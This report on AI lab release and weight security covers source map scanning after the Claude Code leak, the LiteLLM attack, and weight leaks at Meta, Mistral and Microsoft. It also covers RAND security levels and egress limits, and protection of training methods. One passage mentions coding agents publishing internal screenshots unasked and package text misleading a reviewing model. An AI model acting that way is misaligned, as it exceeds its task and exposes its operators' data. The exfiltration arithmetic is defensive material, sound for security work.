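A source map scan that simply searches for the word `sourcesContent` would raise a false alarm on any tool that includes a library for reading source maps. Xie's VibeGuard avoids this by parsing each map as JSON and checking whether the `sourcesContent` field holds any text. Xie also explains that the check has to run at publication, because source maps are normally generated during the build and never appear in the repository, so a check on commits would find nothing.

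Xie proposes running VibeGuard from npm's `prepublishOnly` hook, a script that npm runs automatically before publishing. This is easy to set up, but the hook runs before npm packs the files, so VibeGuard checks the project folder rather than the finished archive. An engineer can also tell npm to skip such scripts. The check is stronger if the build pipeline runs it and nothing else can publish the package. npm lets a package's owner block publishing with stored tokens, which stops engineers from using one to publish from a laptop.

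#### The gate applied to the Claude Code leak

Xie identifies the leaked file as `cli.js.map`, which was 59.8 MB. The table shows which steps would have caught it. The last column covers a map embedded in the program file, which Bun can also produce. The size check assumes that the gate stops any release more than 10% larger than the last one. Nobody appears to have tested this example threshold on real releases.

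| Step | Separate 59.8 MB map, as in version 2.1.88 | Same map embedded in `cli.js` |
|---|---|---|
| Clean checkout | Only if the map was left over from an earlier build | Only if `cli.js` was left over from an earlier build |
| Maps written outside the package | Yes | No, the setting that embeds the map overrides it |
| Allowlist naming only `cli.js` | Yes | No |
| Allowlist naming the whole folder | No | No |
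| Scan for secrets | No, a map is not a credential | No |
| Scan for source maps | Yes | Yes, if it decodes embedded maps |
| Comparison of file lists | Yes, one new file | No |
| Comparison of sizes | Yes | Yes, the file grows by about 80 MB |

The embedded map is larger because encoding it as text adds a third to its size. The size check works regardless of how big the previous version of Claude Code was, since 59.8 MB is more than 10% of any package smaller than 598 MB. But it could miss the map of a small tool inside a big package. If the package were 30 MB, a 2 MB map would pass the size check, and only the file list or the scan would stop it.

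A gate that compares each release with the previous one can miss a mistake that both contain. InfoQ says that more than one version of Claude Code in 2025 included source maps. The second would have matched the first and passed. Step 6 therefore uses an approved record, which changes only when an engineer deliberately changes it.

Engineers will switch off a gate that blocks releases too often. Checking the file list should cause few false alarms, because a bundler merges a large project into a few files whose names seldom change. File sizes change with every release, so the size check needs some tolerance. A sensible way to set the threshold would be to run the check on the last hundred releases and count how many it would have blocked.

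### Automation or a second person

Cherny's remedy for the Claude Code leak was more automation, ITPro reported. Xie goes further, writing that "security enforcement that depends on human review is not enforcement at all". Others want a second person to approve each release. The JavaScript maintainer behind *Adventures in Nodeland* proposed this for the most popular packages.

The Claude Code leak suggests that automated checks prevent accidental disclosure better than a second approver would. Anthropic says nobody bypassed its safeguards, which implies that the faulty package went through the normal process. A second engineer would probably have approved it too, because an approval screen typically shows a version number and a commit, not the archive's contents. Almost anyone would have stopped the release if the screen had shown "new file: cli.js.map, 59.8 MB", but a program would first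 have had to compare the package with the previous release.

An AI model could also help check releases. Xie suggests giving the coding assistant access to the scan, so that it runs the scan before proposing a publish command. This would catch many mistakes early, and a model could also explain to an engineer why a package has grown. But a model would be unreliable as the final check, because coding agents have put internal screenshots in public repositories without being asked to, and text inside the package could mislead a model that reads it. It is safer to let the model raise alarms but never cancel one raised by a fixed rule. There appears to be no published test of a model in this role.

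Requiring a second person to approve releases is more useful against attackers who steal credentials. In October, an intruder needed only two stolen engineer tokens to release the malicious LiteLLM version, because the company had just relaxed its rule that a device in its office must approve each release. The old rule would probably have made the attack easier to notice, although, as Jensen and Wang point out, the intruder could have removed it with the GitHub owner's token.

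In that attack, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the intruder redirected the release system from the repository owner `BerriAI` to a lookalike called `Berri-AI`. A person approving the release could easily miss the added hyphen. A program that compares the name with a stored value would catch it every time, provided the intruder can't edit the stored value.

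Approving a release also doesn't ensure that the approver knows what is in it. On September 5, 2026, before it relaxed the rule, LiteLLM declared stable version 1.100.0, which had a memory fault that later took down one customer's systems. LiteLLM's report on the outage says that a ticket filed three days earlier had correctly identified a problem in that part of the code. Someone presumably used the company's working approval step, but it covered only whether the release should go out.

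The incidents therefore support using both fixed checks and human confirmation. Fixed checks should decide whether a package's contents are acceptable, and nobody should be able to override them at release time. A person should review the gate's list of differences and then confirm that the lab intends to publish, using a device that a stolen token can't imitate.

A lab also needs to guard against weakening its own approval rule. LiteLLM relaxed its rule during a temporary push to ship fixes faster, and any lab racing competitors will feel the same pressure. A second approval device would have removed the bottleneck while keeping the check. If a lab allows an exception, it can make the exception expire automatically after a day and require the same approval to grant it as to publish a release.

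### Recovery after a leak

The lab should start by making the faulty version harder to get. On npm, most people install whatever version carries the label `latest`, and the owner can point that label at an older, clean version within seconds. Container images work similarly. In the October attack, LiteLLM removed the affected labels or pointed them at clean images about two and a half hours after the malicious images appeared, according to The Hacker News. Neither step affects copies people have already downloaded.

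npm lets an owner unpublish a version, which removes it completely, within 72 hours of publication if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, which rules out any popular tool. The owner can still deprecate the version, but that only shows a warning to people who install it. A leak is therefore easier to withdraw if a researcher announces it within hours than if nobody notices it for a month.

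A lab can't remove every copy of code it has published. Companies often keep their own caches of npm packages, and jsDelivr, a public service that delivers npm files to websites, is designed to keep files available even after their owners delete them. Takedown notices work on exact copies on cooperative sites, as Anthropic found, but not on rewrites in another programming language.

A leak may also make later versions of a program easier to reverse-engineer. Spence and colleagues gave two models eight versions of a public compression program, with about 200 lines changed, and both models solved all eight for less than $3 each. An original program of realistic size that did the same job cost about nine to fourteen times as much, and the weaker model solved only three of its eight versions. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the public code being in the models' training data.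 Developers copied Claude Code's source so widely that future models will probably have seen it too. A new version with the same structure would then cost closer to what the modified public program did. This is an inference from one experiment, but it gives labs a reason to move sensitive logic to their servers after a leak instead of only repackaging the client.

The lab should next search the leaked copy for credentials, as thousands of strangers will be doing. Anthropic said that no credentials leaked, while Xie says the source map contained internal database URLs. Both can be true, because a URL without a password isn't a credential, but database URLs often include the password. The lab should revoke every key it finds and then try each one to confirm that it no longer works, a check that would have saved LiteLLM in May. Internal addresses can't be revoked, so engineers should check that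 those systems don't accept connections from outside.

The lab should also retest its permission checks against people who have read them, and replace any decoy or hidden rule that depended on secrecy.

The first announcement of a leak should warn users about fake copies, because criminals were offering fake "leaked Claude Code" downloads within about a day of that leak. The warning should name the official package and download page, tell people not to install anything that claims to be the leaked version, and explain that a program that works properly may still be fake. The March fakes contained no Claude Code, but anyone with the real source could build a working copy and add malware. Even the source is becoming unnecessary, since Koebler reports that mostly functional AI-made clones of Adobe's and Microsoft's products appeared over a few days in October. Customers can protect themselves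 by checking the publisher's name on the npm page or the signature on a desktop app, which a clone can't copy unless the lab has also lost its publishing credentials.

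## Protecting model weights from release and credential mistakes

No closed frontier model's weights appear to have leaked through a packaging error, mostly because the files are so large. A terabyte of weights is about 16,700 times as large as the source map that exposed Claude Code's source code. A leaked key to the weight storage is a more likely danger, because that key is as short as any other and just as easy to include in a release by mistake.

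A lab can't undo a leak of its model weights. It can revoke a leaked key or ship a new client after a source code leak, but a copy of the weights keeps working on hardware the lab doesn't control. The US research organization RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but RAND notes that the weights might reveal it.

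### How weights and AI data have become public

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a set of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to a 2023 letter to Meta from two U.S. senators. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that a link had appeared on the message board 4chan and quotes a Meta spokesperson saying that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

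The leak therefore came from a trusted recipient, or somebody who had posed as one. Nothing suggests that Meta's own pipeline or storage failed. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, which matters because the risk of a leak grows with every copy. If Meta had sent the weights to 500 people and each had a 1% chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%.

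Mistral's leak had the same cause. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, and VentureBeat reported that it came close to GPT-4 on one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantized, meaning that each weight was stored in fewer bits. A watermark can help a company identify who leaked a file and may discourage future leaks, but it doesn't get the file back.

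RAND was referring to these two leaks when it wrote that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, "and arguably two". Both companies had shared their weights with outsiders. A lab that never sends its weights to customers or researchers avoids this kind of leak.

In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that somebody had gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor, soon after it had limited the model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". Like Meta, Anthropic had trusted many outsiders, but a company can switch off access to a hosted model.

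Microsoft exposed private data through a link with the wrong access setting. Its cloud service, Azure, lets users create web links that contain their own permissions. Microsoft's AI researchers put one in a public GitHub repository so that anyone could download some open image-recognition models. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 TB of private data. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft mentions unreleased models among the contents.

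The link also allowed visitors to change and delete files. Wiz points out that an attacker could have hidden malicious code in the models, which other researchers would then have downloaded from a source they trusted.

This mistake was unusually hard to see because the storage account still looked private in Azure, and administrators had no record of the link, which was generated on the user's own computer. The link went public in July 2020. When it expired in October 2021, somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz reported it in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) says that its scanner had found the link but wrongly marked it as a false positive. The repository was meant to share a download link, which may explain the error.

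The closest case to an accidental leak of closed weights involved the Hugging Face token that Wiz found in a deleted copy of a repository. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models at an unnamed AI company, as TechRepublic also reports. An outsider who found the token before Wiz did could probably have downloaded the models.

No leak of a frontier lab's closed weights, by any route, seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. This is only moderately reassuring, because the LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known only when somebody posted the files publicly. A thief who kept the weights private would not have advertised the theft, and the lab might never have noticed it.

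### Size and transfer time

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. An egress limit of 1 MB per second on data leaving the protected network would increase this to a million seconds, or 11.6 days. The last column uses a much stricter limit of 400 KB per hour, an example from RAND.

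| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 MB per second | At 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days | 285 years |
| The same model at 4 bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 5.8 days | 143 years |
| 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each | 35 GB | 4.7 minutes | 9.7 hours | 10 years |
| Claude Code's source map | 59.8 MB | 0.5 seconds | 1 minute | 6.2 days |
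| A credential of 100 characters | 100 bytes | Almost no time | Almost no time | 1 second |

The size of model weights alone gives them little protection. Connections inside data centers are often much faster than 1 gigabit per second, and at 100 gigabits per second a terabyte of weights would take 80 seconds to copy. An egress limit slows bulk copying, but it doesn't protect source code, training methods or keys, which are small enough to get through any limit that people could work under.

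The first row is also too optimistic, because a thief doesn't need every bit. Models still work fairly well at 4 bits per weight, so RAND advises labs to assume that a thief will copy that version. Many large models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any given word, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. It suggests treating a model as at least ten times smaller than its file. The trillion-parameter model would then be 100 GB, which takes 28 hours to copy at 1 MB per second instead of 11.6 days.

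Even 11.6 days might not be enough time to notice a theft. The intruder behind LiteLLM's second malicious release, on October 21, 2026, had got into the company's Agent Platform eleven days earlier, which would have been long enough to copy 950 GB at 1 MB per second. The value of an egress limit therefore depends on how well the lab can detect a slow, steady transfer before it finishes.

RAND proposes much lower limits for research use. Authorized staff could run any code they liked on a server holding the weights, but the total output would stay below 1% of the model's size per year. The limit of 400 KB per hour comes to 3.5 GB per year, or 0.35% of a terabyte. (RAND describes this as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 100 bytes, or nearly 900 bits. The limit is still very strict.)

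RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher, with at most about 50 accounts having a quota. One researcher would need more than 40 years to take the 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter model, but 50 accounts together could take it in ten months, so a lab needs to limit the combined total as well as each person's use.

Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them both ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. Suppose a lab's models write a trillion tokens a day for customers, at about four bytes each. That is 4 TB of legitimate output, four times the size of the model, so a cap on the lab's total traffic would either be too high to prevent theft or so low that it blocked customers' output. But if 10,000 servers share that traffic, each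 sends 400 MB per day. A cap at twice that rate would force a thief with access to one server to wait more than three years for a terabyte.

A download limit at the edge of a lab's own network doesn't help if a leaked key works directly on a cloud storage service, because the files go straight from the provider to the thief. Such a limit would not have affected Microsoft's link, which existed so that strangers could download files quickly. At 1 gigabit per second, anyone could have taken all 38 TB in three and a half days.

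### RAND's security levels

RAND's report on model weights introduced the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that people in the field now commonly use. Each level is a set of measures that should be enough against a certain class of attacker, and includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, encryption where practical |
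| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy, encryption keys in a separate management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores, no direct reading of the files, several people's approval for each new copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Output limits built into hardware, encryption while the model is running |
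| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, except for production use |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that parts of it would probably require government help. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, not a pass-or-fail standard.

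The security levels are designed around attackers, but they also help prevent accidents. SL2 forbids researchers from copying weights for testing onto a laptop, where a backup tool, a build script or theft could expose them. SL3 goes further by letting employees use the model without being able to read the weight files, so they can't publish the files by mistake or steal them.

Labs have not always met even SL2. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but expected this to become rarer. The speaker named no lab, so the talk is weak evidence about any particular company.

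In their safety frameworks, labs promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous. RAND cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks from 2023 as examples and wrote that such documents had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures". Outsiders can check whether newer versions contain concrete plans. A promise of egress limits means little unless the lab gives the rate and says which copies of the weights the limit covers. A lab that promises two-person approval should say who could switch the rule off.

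### Controls for a store of weights

A lab should keep weights in storage accounts that hold nothing else, so that credentials issued for other purposes cannot open them. After the Microsoft leak, Wiz advised companies to keep files for outsiders in a dedicated account. Even a link that granted far too much access would then have exposed only data already meant for the public. Microsoft also recommends that such links cover as few files as possible, such as a single file, and expire within an hour.

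Restricting access to approved machines is probably the best protection against an accidentally published key. If the storage service accepts the key only from the lab's own servers, a stranger who finds it on GitHub can't use it. Azure's links can include this restriction, and RAND's SL2 requires staff to use a hardware security key and to reach weights from the internal network or through a secure connection to it. This control fails if malware gets onto an approved machine, because the malware then has the owner's access.

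SL3 therefore removes direct access to the files. Staff work through software that lets them use the weights without copying them, for example by sending text to the model and receiving text back. This software needs careful design. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight on request, which a program could call a trillion times to collect the whole model.

Some researchers, however, need more than text. RAND acknowledges that many tools, including popular ones for debugging and for studying how models work inside, require full access to the weights. It suggests doing this work on isolated computers, in rooms where people can't bring storage devices in or out. This is expensive and inconvenient, and a lab under competitive pressure will be tempted to make exceptions.

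RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each complete copy of the weights, such as one for a new data center. It suggests allowing no more than 20 people to make copies. It also says no one should be able to bypass the approval rule, for example by using a feature that forces changes through. Two years later, LiteLLM's October attacker used the GitHub owner's stolen token to exploit this weakness.

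Azure let users create sharing links without approval, including the Microsoft link that gave full control of an entire storage account until 2051. A second approver might have caught the mistake if the approval screen had shown those terms. According to Wiz, an organization can prevent users from creating such links by themselves by blocking ordinary users' access to the account's master key, which they need to sign that kind of link. A lab has to block ways around approval before an approval rule can be effective.

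Ordinary encryption protects weights on disk and in transit, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Encryption in use, or confidential computing, keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor. The processor first proves which software it is running, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list. A leaked storage credential then gives an attacker only encrypted data. This protection fails if the same credential also unlocks the key service, so the lab has to manage access to storage and to the key service separately.

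RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on only a few points, and one was that confidential computing would be the next big improvement. However, RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024.

A lab should also never put weights in general-purpose build images, the container images that many teams use as a starting point for their own work. Frontier weights are too big to slip in unnoticed, but a smaller model's weights could. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up 3.5 GB, and container images for AI software are often several gigabytes already. If an engineer leaves such a file in the build directory, it can end up in the image, just as a stray `.env` file can. The lab can instead have each server fetch the weights when it starts, using a short-lived credential that works only on that server. It can also check finished images for common weight file formats or any unexpectedly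 large file.

These controls would have prevented some of the recorded cases but not others:

| Case | Cause | Control that would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Trusted recipient | Hosting the model instead of sending out weights |
| Mistral, 2024 | Trusted recipient | Hosting the model; the watermark didn't prevent the leak |
| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Wrong access setting | A separate account for public files, short expiry |
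| Unnamed AI company, reported 2025 | Leaked credential | A token that works only from approved machines |

The last column leaves out egress limits because they would not have prevented these incidents. The recipients of Meta's and Mistral's models had obtained their copies legitimately, Microsoft's link was meant for downloads, and the token gave access to models stored with an outside company. The case for egress limits rests on the risk of theft from inside a lab's own network, and no such theft has become public.

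### Training methods are easier to lose than weights

In 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal code on GitHub, and their access became public in September. They started with OpenAI's user forum, not a packaging mistake. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, the forum software contained a flaw in an image-processing tool. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum software had not adopted the fix.

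The second cause was a misconfigured sign-in system, which let the forum problem spread to OpenAI's code. Some of the login tokens on the forum server belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on internal services. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库*, an article by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (2026), reports that the researchers used one employee's ChatGPT account to reach the company's main repository. They read some files and submitted one proposed change to prove they could, then stopped.

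The researchers were taking part in OpenAI's program for reporting security flaws, and the company paid them $6,500. It also revoked the affected tokens and limited what a forum login could open. (Deutscher dates the access to June 23 and 24, while 第一财经 dates it to late July.)

Accounts differ on how serious this was. Deutscher cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". According to 第一财经, OpenAI described limited reading of code and repository information, not wholesale access. Both can be true, because the first account describes what the repository contained and the second describes what the researchers accessed. A thief would have taken more. OpenAI seems to have taken the episode seriously. 第一财经 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security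 work.

People familiar with OpenAI's systems told 第一财经 that the repository held no model weights. That is consistent with SL2, which allows weights only on access-controlled servers and forbids copying them as ordinary files. But labs cannot separate training methods from code in the same way, because engineers write the methods into the code. A file describing a training recipe might be 20 KB, which would take three minutes to copy out even under RAND's limit of 400 KB per hour.

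*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's security levels to training methods. It cites evidence that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year of improvements could do almost three times as much with the same computers.

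Their report renames the original levels as weight security levels and adds five parallel levels for methods, which it calls insights. A lab might aim for the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its methods if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. Protecting methods at the higher levels burdens daily work more than protecting weights does, because methods exist in documents, chat messages and people's heads as well as in code.

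Some measures in the new framework concern the build pipeline. The second level forbids API keys in code that runs on customers' computers. The third adds fixed versions and audits for outside libraries, and a separate environment for copying in other people's repositories. These third-level measures might have limited the damage from the malicious packages that OpenAI's employees installed in May. The fourth level adds reproducible builds.

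Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization, which gives each person and system access only to the research they need, as the most important principle for protecting methods. OpenAI's main repository was close to the opposite, since a single employee's account gave access to a large part of the company's code. Keeping everything in one place helps engineers reuse each other's work and test changes across the whole system. Splitting up all the code would make both harder, so a lab could begin by separating only the code for unreleased training methods.

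The new framework also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems, but only from the fourth level up. That rule might not have helped OpenAI, because the researchers read its code through OpenAI's own assistant. They would have been able to read much less if the connection between ChatGPT and GitHub had given each employee's assistant access only to the repositories needed for current work.
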